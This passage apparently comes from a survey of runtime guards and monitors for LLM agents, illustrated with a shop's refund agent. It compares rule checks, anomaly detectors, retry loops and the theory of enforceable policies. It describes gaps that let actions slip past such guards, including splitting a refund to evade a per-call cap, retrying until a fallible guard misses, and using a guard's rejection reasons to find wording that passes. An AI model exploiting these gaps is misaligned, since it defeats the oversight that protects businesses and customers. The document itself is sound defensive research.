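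*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for authorising tool calls. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. Separate policy packs each contain the rules for one kind of action, and Uchibeke has published 21 of them, including one for refunds.

When the payment agent makes its call, the software first checks that the agent's passport is active and that it lists refunds as a capability. It then finds the refund pack and checks that the agent's identity has been verified to the level the pack requires. Finally, it applies the pack's rules, one of which denies any amount above the passport's limit per transaction. With that limit at £100, the software denies the £480 refund. It also denies the call if the passport is invalid or the policy is missing.

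This check ignores what the agent believes and how it explains itself. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested how much that helps by replaying 4,371 attempts from a public contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent, using 14 models with and without the check. Where the policy allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models alone paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 runs still contained a successful payment.

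The improvement is small in absolute terms, because the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in only 0.2% of runs, and five of them never did. With the check, though, the result no longer depends on which model the bank uses. Allowing for the fact that many runs came from the same contest sessions, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.38% per session.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the passport's reference software. The contest data contain no ordinary customers, so the test gives no false positive rate. The check confirms where the money went but not whether anyone was entitled to it, so a payment to an approved recipient can still be illegitimate.

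### What goes wrong between the policy and the check

The first danger is that a rule may not mean the same thing as the policy it is supposed to enforce. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write AgentSpec rules and inspected its failures. o1 turned the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. A speed limit for fog and rain became a limit that applied only in the fast lane. A rule to protect sensitive files covered the files named in the examples but missed similar ones. o1's rules caught 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the robot's dangerous actions, and they prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios.

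People make such mistakes too. "Refunds may not exceed £100" could apply to each payment or each order. If the shop applies the limit to each payment, an agent can refund £480 for one order in five payments of £96. The first version of the Open Agent Passport has this weakness because it judges every call separately. Uchibeke has drafted a second version that keeps running totals.

The designs differ in how easily someone can find a mistranslation. A developer can read a fixed rule before switching it on, and can test it on last month's refunds to see which ones it would have stopped. GuardAgent writes new code for each request, so nobody can review it in advance, and two similar requests may get different checks. A developer can review ShieldAgent's rules, but there may be hundreds of them, and the weights make it harder to predict which violations the guard will block.

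The second danger is a case that no rule covers. Suppose the payment agent can also issue gift cards, and it sends the customer one worth £480. A rule triggered by refunds never fires. What happens next depends on the guard's default:

| Guard | Who turns the policy into checks? | What happens if no rule applies? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A person or a model, in advance | The action goes ahead |
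| GuardAgent | A model, for each request | The action goes ahead |
| ShieldAgent | A model, in advance; experts may review the rules | The action goes ahead, unless ε is above zero |
| AgentTrust | A person, in advance | The action goes ahead, unless the operator changes the default |
| Open Agent Passport | A person, in advance | The software denies any kind of action that the passport does not list |

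The passport would stop the gift card because it permits only refunds. It restricts the kinds of action an agent can take, but it doesn't catch everything that can be wrong with a permitted action.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a second check for cases that the policy misses. The agent must give a reason for each action, and the guard tests whether the action fits that reason and the information the agent had. If the billing agent says it is refunding the full price of a £48 order, a payment of £84 does not fit. In a test on cloud infrastructure, policy rules stopped 93% of the unsafe actions and this check stopped the other 7%. That result comes from He and Yu's own prototype and benchmark. An agent that is consistently wrong about the price would also give a reason that fits the wrong payment.

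The third danger is a vague rule. If the shop's policy promises a "reasonable refund", no code can test for that until someone defines it. The shop could choose an amount, such as the price plus postage. That makes the check predictable, but it will be wrong for a customer whose faulty kettle also ruined a worktop. A model asked to refine the rule, as in ShieldAgent, may also choose an amount, which would in effect set the shop's policy.

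Alternatively, a fixed rule can decide when a judgement is needed and leave the judgement itself to a person or a model. In AgentSpec, the shop could allow refunds up to the order price and send any refund between that price and the cap to a person. It could instead use `llm_self_examine`, but then the model that proposed the refund would judge whether its own proposal was reasonable.

### Why fixed checks usually come first

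Many guards run fixed checks first and use a model for what remains, partly because a fixed check takes milliseconds and a model often takes more than a second. Clear violations also need no judgement. If the limit is £100, a fixed check rejects a £480 payment whatever the conversation contains, whereas a persuasive explanation might lead a model to approve it.

Yang measured what a model adds by combining AgentTrust's rules with the language model DeepSeek-V3. If the rules blocked an action, that was final. Otherwise the model judged it as well, and the stricter verdict applied. Yang's error rates correspond to these counts:

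| Guard | 300 cases: dangerous actions missed | 300 cases: safe actions flagged | 630 cases: dangerous actions missed | 630 cases: safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 7 of 129 | 3 of 133 | 22 of 344 | 4 of 188 |
| Model only | 3 of 129 | 10 of 133 | 6 of 344 | 6 of 188 |
| Rules, then model | 1 of 129 | 12 of 133 | 1 of 344 | 9 of 188 |

The combination missed fewer dangerous actions than either part alone, but it also flagged more safe ones. The rules would probably do worse on new cases, because Yang used the 630 cases to find gaps, added rules to fill them, and then tested on the same cases.

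Overall accuracy on the 300 cases fell from 95.0% to 88.0% when the model was added. Judging by the counts, most of this drop came from actions that deserved only a warning but received a stricter verdict. Yang found that the model judged routine work, such as copying files to a test server, cautiously because it lacked information about the company's environment and rules.

The order also limits the harm a bad judgement can do. In Yang's combination the model can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, so a mistaken or manipulated model can raise a false alarm but cannot release a payment that a rule has blocked. It also cannot approve the correct £53 refund if a rule blocks everything above the order price. To allow that refund, the shop would have to make the price rule refer it to a model or a person, and keep the automatic block for the £100 cap.

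## How does a guard detect faults that no rule names?

The shop had no rule about gift cards, so most of the rule-based guards would have let the £480 card through. A detector that learns from examples might still stop it, either because the card resembles faults in its training data or because it resembles nothing in the shop's normal work. Such a detector needs a signal to measure, data to learn from and a way to decide when to raise an alarm, often a numerical threshold.

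### AgentDoG 1.5: a judge of whole trajectories

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of small language models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that classify an agent's trajectory as safe or unsafe. One unsafe step makes the whole trajectory unsafe. A trajectory still counts as safe if the agent receives a harmful instruction and ignores it, so the label depends on the agent's actions as well as its inputs.

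A second version of the model diagnoses unsafe trajectories. It identifies the source of the risk, how the agent failed, and the harm that followed. For example, a tool result may be corrupted, the agent may act on it without checking it, and a financial loss may follow.

Liu and colleagues generated synthetic training data. A planning model received a combination of source, failure and harm and outlined a task in which that combination could occur. The software then expanded the outline into a full trajectory in which the agent either handled the risk or failed to, and GPT-5.4 wrote out the reasoning from the evidence to the verdict.

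They kept only about 1,000 examples from this pool. To choose them, they computed the direction in which training on each example in the pool would push the model's parameters. They picked the examples that best matched the direction that makes correct verdicts more likely on a small set of target cases.

AgentDoG writes a short analysis and then a verdict. It has no numerical threshold that an operator could adjust to reduce false alarms.

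The table compares two versions of the model with GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, R-Judge and ATBench. Other researchers built R-Judge. ATBench has 1,000 trajectories, about half of them unsafe, and was built in much the same way as AgentDoG's training data. The error rates follow from the reported precision (the share of flagged trajectories that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe trajectories that the model flags).

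| Model | R-Judge accuracy | ATBench accuracy | ATBench: safe trajectories flagged | ATBench: unsafe trajectories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 92.2% | 72.4% | 35% | 20% |
| The same size, trained on verdicts and diagnoses together | 90.4% | 78.4% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 73.7% | 40% | 13% |

A model small enough to run cheaply roughly matched GPT-5.4, but a guard that flags between a fifth and a third of safe trajectories would be hard to use. The best model named the right source for 75% of unsafe trajectories and the right harm for 63%, but the right failure for only 28%. An agent that has to correct its work needs to know the failure most of all.

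As a runtime guard, AgentDoG holds the agent's final reply, reads everything that led up to it, and releases or blocks it. Liu and colleagues chose this point because checking every tool call would slow down long tasks and because most agent frameworks provide a hook there. Any payment the agent made has already gone through by then, so they tested the guard only on cases where the reply itself does the harm, for example by leaking hidden instructions. On one benchmark, the guard reduced unsafe replies from 109 to 70 out of 260. On another, it reduced them from 33 to 15 out of 35, while Llama Guard 3, an older content filter, reduced them to 14. Liu and colleagues did not report how many harmless replies the guard blocked.

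### GUARDIAN: looking for the odd one out

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses no labelled examples. It treats a discussion between agents as a graph that changes over time. Each agent in each round is a node, and each message that an agent reads from the previous round is an edge. BERT, a text model, turns every reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the reply's content.

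An encoder then compresses the vectors and the pattern of connections, and two decoders try to rebuild them. The compressed version has room for common patterns but not for every oddity. A typical reply therefore comes back almost intact, while an unusual one comes back distorted. Training minimises the rebuilding error

*L* = *αL<sub>att</sub>* + (1 − *α*)*L<sub>stru</sub>*,

where *L<sub>att</sub>* is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt reply vectors, *L<sub>stru</sub>* measures mistakes about which agents wrote to which, and *α* sets the balance between them. A further term penalises the encoder for keeping too much detail.

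GUARDIAN learns from earlier rounds of the discussion it is guarding, excluding agents it has already removed. Its stated rule is to remove every agent whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold τ, but in the worked examples it removes the highest-scoring agent after each round. In one example, four agents disagreed about a maths problem. GUARDIAN removed an agent instructed to mislead the others, then one that had made an honest mistake, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer. A guard that always removes the highest-scoring agent would also remove one from a team that had made no mistakes.

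In teams of four agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, the detection rate ranged from 67% to 95% depending on the dataset and the type of error. This measure gives more weight to errors that the guard catches early. Zhou and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the teams' final answers. On maths problems with GPT-4o, where errors arose without any attack, accuracy was 52.3% in an ordinary debate and 78.5% with GUARDIAN. But DyLAN, a framework that picks the most useful agents and stops when they agree, reached 76.4% without an anomaly detector, so much of the gain over ordinary debate may not require one.

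A longer history did not always help either. With seven GPT-3.5-turbo agents, the full version of GUARDIAN scored 45.5% on the maths problems, while a simpler version that looked only at the current round scored 53.2%.

### SAIGuard: estimating a message's effect before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses rebuilding errors, but it learns from earlier normal runs and checks a message before its recipient reads it. The researchers had noticed that an error can be hard to detect in any single agent but easy to detect in the team as a whole. When they corrupted a tool that one of six agents used, no agent's internal state, as they represented it, moved by more than 3% from its normal value, while the team's combined state moved by 52%.

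The guard works in four steps:

1. It encodes each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector *h<sub>i</sub>*. It appends the encoded message to the recipient's vector and zeros to everyone else's.
2. A graph neural network passes information along the team's connections. Each layer stands for one round of conversation. This gives a predicted state *x<sub>i</sub>* for each agent, and pooling these gives a state *g* for the whole team.
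3. A decoder that has learned only from normal runs rebuilds the states. The errors are *e<sub>i</sub>* = ‖*x̂<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*‖² for each agent and *e<sub>g</sub>* = ‖*ĝ* − *g*‖² for the team, where the hats mark the rebuilt versions.
4. The guard stops the message if *e<sub>g</sub>* > τ<sub>sys</sub> or if any *e<sub>i</sub>* > τ<sub>agent</sub>.

The network only estimates how the vectors would change and does not generate the replies the agents would write, although Shi and colleagues call this a simulation.

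Both thresholds come from the errors in normal runs:

τ = median + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the errors from their median. A few extreme runs barely affect it. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve, so the default of *k* = 3 corresponds to the rule of three standard deviations.

Suppose five normal messages between the shop's agents give agent-level errors of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.01, so τ<sub>agent</sub> = 0.10 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.01, or about 0.144. If the team-level errors have a median of 0.04 and a MAD of 0.005, τ<sub>sys</sub> is about 0.062. Two new messages arrive:

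| | Threshold | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agent-level error | 0.144 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Team-level error | 0.062 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Verdict | | Deliver | Stop |

Message B looks acceptable for each agent, and the guard detects it only from the team-level error. With *k* = 1, τ<sub>agent</sub> would be about 0.115, and the guard would stop message A and even one of the five normal messages. With *k* = 6, τ<sub>sys</sub> would be about 0.084, and message B would get through. In the tests, values of *k* from 2 to 4 worked best.

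Averaged over four types of attack and four team layouts, SAIGuard cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%, while the best competing detector cut it to 16.5%. The teams' accuracy rose from 63.8% to 89.8% with SAIGuard. Its decoder had learned only from normal runs, so this is a fair test on unseen faults. SAIGuard still outperformed the competing detectors when Shi and colleagues changed the agents' language model or enlarged the team to up to 80 agents.

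On one dataset the guard's precision was 98.4% and its recall 99.0%. The usual set-up had three attacks among eight agents. If three in eight messages were faulty, the guard's false positive rate was about 1%. In a deployment where 5 in 1,000 messages are faulty, the guard would catch nearly all of the faulty ones but also raise about 10 false alarms for every 1,000 messages.

The false positive rate might be higher in practice, because Shi and colleagues set the thresholds on the normal runs used to train the decoder. A decoder usually rebuilds its training examples better than new ones, so the thresholds may be too strict for new messages.

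### Predicting trouble several steps ahead

An anomaly detector compares the present with the past. Other guards try to estimate where a task is heading. Pro2Guard, a later project by the designers of AgentSpec that now goes by the name ProbGuard, does this with a Markov chain, He and Yu explain. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The chance *p*(*s*) of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state *s* is

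*p*(*s*) = ∑ *P*(*s* → *s′*) *p*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, *p* is 1 for an unsafe state, and *p* is 0 for a task that has ended safely.

In an example with invented probabilities, the billing agent makes a wrong payment 2% of the time after reading the order record and otherwise finishes safely. If it has not read the record, it makes a wrong payment 20% of the time, reads the record 50% of the time, and finishes safely the other 30%. The risk of a wrong payment before it reads the record is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21. A guard that intervenes when the risk exceeds 0.1 would act before the agent had proposed any payment.

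The probabilities can come from counting moves between states in recorded runs, but someone has to define the states first. If the states record only whether the agent has read the order, an agent that reads it and then misplaces the decimal point appears to be in the low-risk state.

The guard in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns its own states. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard keeps a running summary of the task in a fixed number of values, which it updates at every step instead of rereading the history. Before each action, it predicts the summary that would follow and uses that prediction to estimate the probability that the action is itself hazardous and the probability that the task is building up to a hazard.

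Both scores come from labelled trajectories. For the build-up score, the target is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 otherwise. The guard smooths this score in two ways, with a long-running average and an average over the latest few steps, and combines them with the immediate score in a "noisy-or" formula. Leaving out the weights that DreamGuard applies, the formula is

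*S* = 1 − (1 − *p<sub>now</sub>*)(1 − *p<sub>long</sub>*)(1 − *p<sub>recent</sub>*).

With scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, *S* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.69, so several weak signs add up to a strong one. The guard blocks the action if the immediate score reaches one threshold, and pauses it if *S* reaches another.

To set the hold threshold, Lin, Yu and colleagues record the highest *S* in each of *n* safe trajectories and sort these values. The threshold is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of safe trajectories in which they tolerate an alarm. With 99 safe trajectories and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th value, and five of the 99 would trigger a hold.

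On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe test trajectories and 3.7% of the safe ones. Its early interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. The false positive rates of all the guards tested there are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably contained very few safe trajectories, and 3.7% may be a single false alarm.

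HalluProp makes its prediction before any agent has written a word. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, give it each agent's role description, the user's question and the map of who reads whom. A poor match between role and question gives agent *i* a risk *π<sub>i</sub>* of going wrong by itself. For each connection the model also estimates *t<sub>ji</sub>*, the probability that an error by agent *j* passes to agent *i*. The total risk is

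*h<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − (1 − *π<sub>i</sub>*) ∏ (1 − *t<sub>ji</sub>h<sub>j</sub>*),

where the product runs over the agents whose output agent *i* reads. An agent with a risk of 0.1 that reads one colleague with a risk of 0.5, over a connection that passes on errors with probability 0.4, has a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Agents can read one another in circles, so the software repeats the calculation until the values settle, which took about three rounds.

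The model learns from agents' answers that the researchers have marked right or wrong. Given one agent that goes wrong and one that doesn't, it ranks the first as riskier 84.6% of the time on average, but only 75% to 81% of the time on medical questions. It picks out the riskiest agent rather than applying a threshold. Cutting off that agent's messages gave an average accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 63.5% for GUARDIAN and 55.7% for ordinary debate. Rewriting the agent's role to make it more cautious gave 67.6%.

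The tests suited this method because Lin, Wang and colleagues gave some agents vague or misleading roles, and a fault in a role description is visible in advance. But the billing agent's role fits a refund question, so HalluProp would have had no basis for predicting the misplaced decimal point.

### Does unusual mean wrong?

If the shop's agents had never issued a gift card, the £480 card would stand out. So would the first gift card that a customer had actually asked for. How far a detector runs into this problem depends on what it has learned from:

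| Detector | Signal | Learns from | Acts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 | The whole trajectory | Safe and unsafe examples | The model writes "unsafe" |
| GUARDIAN | Replies and connections that it rebuilds badly | Earlier rounds of the same discussion | An agent has the highest score |
| SAIGuard | Predicted states that it rebuilds badly | Normal runs | An error exceeds median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD |
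| Pro2Guard | The current state of the task | Probabilities of moving between states | The chance of an unsafe state is too high |
| DreamGuard | Immediate risk and risk that builds up | Trajectories with hazardous steps marked | A score reaches a threshold set on safe trajectories |
| HalluProp | Roles, question and connections | Agents' right and wrong answers | An agent has the highest risk |

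GUARDIAN and SAIGuard depend most directly on the assumption that unusual means wrong. But a detector trained on labelled faults also has to extrapolate when work is unlike its examples, and a threshold set on one kind of safe work may not suit another.

A direct test would train a detector on one kind of legitimate work and count its alarms on another. The closest evidence comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues, who ran DreamGuard on three further benchmarks without changing its thresholds. They also ran AgentDoG 1.5 on all four:

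| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe caught | DreamGuard: safe flagged | AgentDoG 1.5: unsafe caught | AgentDoG 1.5: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 25.3% | 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 37.0% | 0.9% |

On benchmarks other than the one it was tuned on, DreamGuard's false positive rate was about three to eight times higher than its original level, and it missed about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories. AgentDoG was even less consistent. On SafetyDrift, it flagged safe trajectories slightly more often than unsafe ones, which makes its verdicts worthless there. On ASSE-Security, it hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed 63% of the faults.

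The benchmarks contain different faults as well as different legitimate tasks, so unfamiliar tasks may not explain the whole change. The scoring also put AgentDoG at a disadvantage, because an alarm at any step counted against the whole trajectory, while AgentDoG is meant to give one verdict at the end. Even so, a guard's false positive rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

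Lin, Yu and colleagues got a similar result in a live test, in which they attached DreamGuard to an agent running on GPT-5.1 and gave it 100 cases from ASSE-Security. They set α to 0.6, which tolerates alarms on 60% of the safe calibration trajectories. The agent still completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49 without a guard, and the number of unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 9 to 35 out of 48. The guard was useful, but the 60% target was a poor guide to how it would behave on these tasks.

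The assumption also fails when a fault is common enough to look normal. Suppose the billing agent forgot the postage in most of the recorded runs and nobody noticed. A decoder trained on those runs would easily rebuild the mistake, and the correct £53 refund would stand out. The median and MAD would not help, because they protect the threshold only from a few odd runs, and here most runs share the mistake.

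GUARDIAN can mistake a correct reply for a fault within a single discussion. If three of four agents share a blind spot and make the same error, the fourth agent's correct reply is the unusual one, and removing it leaves the team with only the wrong answer.

Some faults look normal on everything these detectors measure. "Refund £480" and "refund £48" would probably produce similar vectors because the wording is almost identical, and the shop may well pay £480 refunds on other orders. Comparing the amount with the order record is simpler and more reliable.

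An operator can reduce false alarms by resetting the thresholds using its own safe runs, as Lin, Yu and colleagues suggest for DreamGuard. This does not help the detector distinguish new work from faulty work. If the operator's safe runs score higher than the benchmark's, the threshold has to rise, and the guard will miss some faults it used to catch. An alarm from one of these detectors is therefore a better reason to look up a record or ask a person than to block the action.

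## What can a guard do when a check fails?

A failed check shows that something may be wrong with a message or action, but often not what should happen instead. For the £480 refund, a guard has six possible responses:

| Response | What happens to the refund | What the guard needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The payment agent never receives the instruction, and the customer waits. | A reason to think £480 is wrong |
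| Rewrite in place | The guard changes £480 to £48 and delivers the message. | The right amount |
| Return with a reason | The billing agent gets the message back, looks up the order and tries again. | An explanation that the agent can act on |
| Undo the last step | The software restores the billing agent to its state before the mistake. | The step that caused the error, and a saved copy of the state before it |
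| Warn and proceed | The payment agent receives the instruction with a note that £480 exceeds the order price. | A reason for doubt, and an agent that heeds warnings |
| Ask a person | An employee approves, rejects or changes the refund. | Someone with the authority to decide, and the evidence to show them |

### Rewriting requires the right answer

Blocking requires the least information. A guard can use the £100 cap to stop a £480 refund, but it can't work out the right amount from the cap alone. If it lowered the refund to the highest permitted amount, it would send £100, which satisfies the policy but overpays the customer by £52. With the order record, the guard could fill in the correct amount, £48, but the same correction would underpay a customer whom the shop also owes £5 for postage.

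Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, therefore set two conditions for a rewrite. Their guard checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the policy forbids a call *x*, a search program can go through a finite list of alternatives for a call *x′* that satisfies

EditOK(*x*, *x′*) and *D*(*x′*) = allow,

where *D* is the policy's decision and EditOK defines which changes preserve what the user wanted. In their example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search can lower the amount to 40, but only if the task allows a smaller amount. Lean then proves that the policy permits the new call. For the refund, such a proof would show that £100 is within the cap. The shop would still have to specify in EditOK that only the amount owed will do.

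Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded calls from customer-service tasks. Of the 252 calls that the guard had denied because of a wrong value, the search found a permitted edit for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. It found none for the other 164, although a suitable edit may exist outside the list it searched.

Rewriting is easier when the fault is in the wording. *RAIL Guard* (2026) scores text on eight dimensions of responsible AI. If the text scores too low, either a separate safety-tuned model rewrites it using the scores, or the guard returns the scores so that the original model can try again. A model can usually fix a rude sentence because many replacements are acceptable, but writing well doesn't help it find the one right amount for a refund.

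### What the agent needs to be told

Returning the message leaves the correction to the billing agent, which can look up the order and may have information about the postage. The result depends on what the guard's notice contains. If the notice includes only the cap, the agent may simply request £100.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested four kinds of notice. Their agents managed simulated computer infrastructure, in which a record could change after an agent had read it. In 1,839 cases, such a change had made the agent's action unsafe and a guard had blocked it. Four small open models then decided whether to try the action again, which was never safe:

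| What the notice contained | Share of cases in which the agent tried again |
|---|---|
| The record has changed; a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record has changed; its current contents | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed; the current contents | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the current record and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the failed condition added only 3.6 points. The guard stays in place whatever the notice contains, so a better notice mainly prevents pointless retries.

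Sankar and colleagues compared bare denials with denials that included the broken rule and a hint. With the added information, agents recovered 48 actions, up from 34, and average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%. Four of the five models did better, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once under each condition, so chance may explain some of these differences.

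Giving an agent the reason its action was rejected doesn't help if no acceptable version of the action exists. Sankar and colleagues also ran their guard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in sessions that had no permission to change anything and no way to get it. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks, but it also fell from 53.1% to 12.5% for harmless tasks, even though the guard gave the agents reasons.

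A warning gives the agent the same information but lets it carry on. *EviACT* (2026), a system for repairing software, solved 81.0% of 300 coding tasks when its checks were binding and 72.7% when the same checks were only advisory.

### The retry loop

Most guards that return work to the agent follow some version of this loop:

```
retries = 0
history = []
action = agent.propose()

loop:
    verdict, reason = guard.check(action)
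    if verdict is PASS:
        execute(action)
        stop
    history.append(action, reason)
    if retries == MAX_RETRIES or last_two_failures_match(history):
        hand_to_person(history)      # the action stays blocked
        stop
    retries = retries + 1
    action = agent.revise(history)
```

Suppose the limit is two retries and the guard's first notice mentions only the cap. The billing agent lowers the refund to £100. The guard returns it again because the customer paid only £48. The agent looks up the order and sends £48, which passes on the last permitted retry. If the agent had sent £480 a second time, the second failure would have matched the first and an employee would have taken over at once.

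Developers limit retries in different ways. Naik and colleagues' guard allows a configurable number of retries, and Claude Code's auto mode also limits repeated denials. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives the agent a fixed number of retries. Each retry starts from the same state, because the blocked action never ran. *RELAY* (2026), which restores old software builds, stops its automatic repairs when two attempts in a row end in the same failure. It also sets aside cases where a necessary resource is permanently unavailable, since no revision could help.

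A guard can still block a faulty action when it reaches its retry limit. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a method that makes a model generate tool calls until one complies with the rules. The paper proves that if the agent has followed the rules so far, any call the method returns will also follow them. If the method finds no such call within a set number of rounds, it returns an error, so the task may fail but no forbidden call is made.

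Without a limit on retries, a false positive can trap the agent. Suppose the billing agent correctly requests a £53 refund, and the guard rejects it because the order record shows £48. The agent can repeat the request forever, using up time and money while the customer gets nothing. It may also change the refund to £48, so the guard turns a correct refund into a wrong one.

Unlimited retries also give a fallible guard more chances to miss a fault. If each faulty attempt has an independent probability *m* of passing, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

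1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With the 20% miss rate from the earlier example, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 59% after four attempts and 89% after ten. The real risk rises more slowly if the agent keeps sending the same message, because the guard will probably judge it the same way each time. It rises faster if the agent uses the guard's reasons to work out which wording gets through. Retrying doesn't raise the risk with a fixed check on the amount.

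### What can a monitor guarantee?

Computer scientists studied the limits of such monitors long before anyone built agents from language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. It modelled these monitors as security automata, which consist of states and rules for moving between states. For example, a policy might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no rule for sending a message, so the automaton halts the program if it tries to send one.

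Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, such as a refund exceeding £100. Every violation of such a property becomes final at a particular step, and the monitor can halt the program just before that step. "Every customer who returns goods eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because the refund could still come however long the customer has waited. Adding a 14-day deadline would make it one, but halting the agent would not enforce it, because the deadline would still pass.

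Schneider also considered notifying the program of a violation so that it could choose another step, as a retry loop does. This option lets the program carry on working, but it does not enlarge the set of policies that a monitor can enforce.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. In one example, cable car passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If someone boards without showing one, an insertion automaton can add the missing step. An automaton that can only halt must either turn away a passenger who was about to show a ticket or risk giving someone a free ride.

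Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for a monitor. Let σ be the sequence of actions that the program proposes, *A*(σ) the sequence that the monitor lets out, and *P* the policy:

- **Soundness:** *A*(σ) always satisfies *P*.
- **Transparency:** if σ already satisfies *P*, then *A*(σ) is equivalent to σ.

Soundness and transparency are each trivial to achieve alone. A guard that blocks everything is sound as long as doing nothing breaks no rule, and a guard that passes everything is transparent. A real guard violates soundness when it misses a forbidden action and transparency when it blocks an acceptable one.

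Ligatti and colleagues consider monitors that must pass on each valid action before considering the next one. They prove that if a program can take any action in any order, monitors that can suppress or insert actions enforce exactly the same policies as one that can only halt the program. For such programs, editing helps only if the monitor may delay, drop or add actions as long as the overall effect stays the same.

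A guard often cannot delay an agent's actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a policy under which a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent confirms and then release both, but this fails if the agent needs the payment's result before it can write the confirmation. A guard that has to decide on each action as it comes cannot enforce the policy. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. Ray proves that letting such a guard substitute one action for another does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce, although it may allow more work to continue.

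### How a language-model rewriter breaks both requirements

A rewriter can break soundness because its own output may be faulty. A model told only that £480 is above the cap may change it to £100, or it may correct the amount but drop a digit from the order number. The guard can catch such faults, if its checks cover them, by checking the rewritten message as if it were new. In Sankar and colleagues' design, even a repaired call that Lean has proved permissible goes through the ordinary check again.

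The rewriter breaks transparency when it changes a message that was already acceptable. If it processes every message, it may shorten "refund £48 once the goods arrive" to "refund £48". A developer can largely prevent this by calling the rewriter only after a failed check and forwarding everything else unchanged. But the check can still fail a good message, and the rewriter may then change a correct £53 to £48. Ligatti and colleagues allow changes that preserve meaning, but they assume that someone has defined which sequences are equivalent, and no one has a complete definition for messages in ordinary English.

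They also note that a monitor cannot insert data that it cannot produce, such as a password. Similarly, a guard without access to the order record cannot produce the correct refund amount. This limit is easy to overlook when the guard is a language model, because it will readily write a plausible amount anyway.

### DeAction: correcting agents that drift off task

When a guard sends work back to an agent, it changes what the agent proposes next. Ray therefore warns that tests on recorded runs may not show how well the guard balances safety against completing tasks. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested their guard, DeAction, on both recorded and live runs. DeAction protects computer-use agents, which read screenshots and operate a computer by clicking and typing.

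DeAction compares each action with the user's request rather than with a written policy. An action fails if it follows instructions from someone other than the user, has harmful or unauthorised effects, or can't reasonably count as part of the task. A slow or unsuccessful attempt at the task still passes.

The check has two stages. In the fast first stage, a language model decides whether the action obviously serves the request, such as opening the email program to send an email. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences, and compares them with the request. If the action fails the check, the agent receives this analysis and proposes another action, up to three times. To save time, the guard reads a one-sentence summary of each earlier step instead of the old screenshots.

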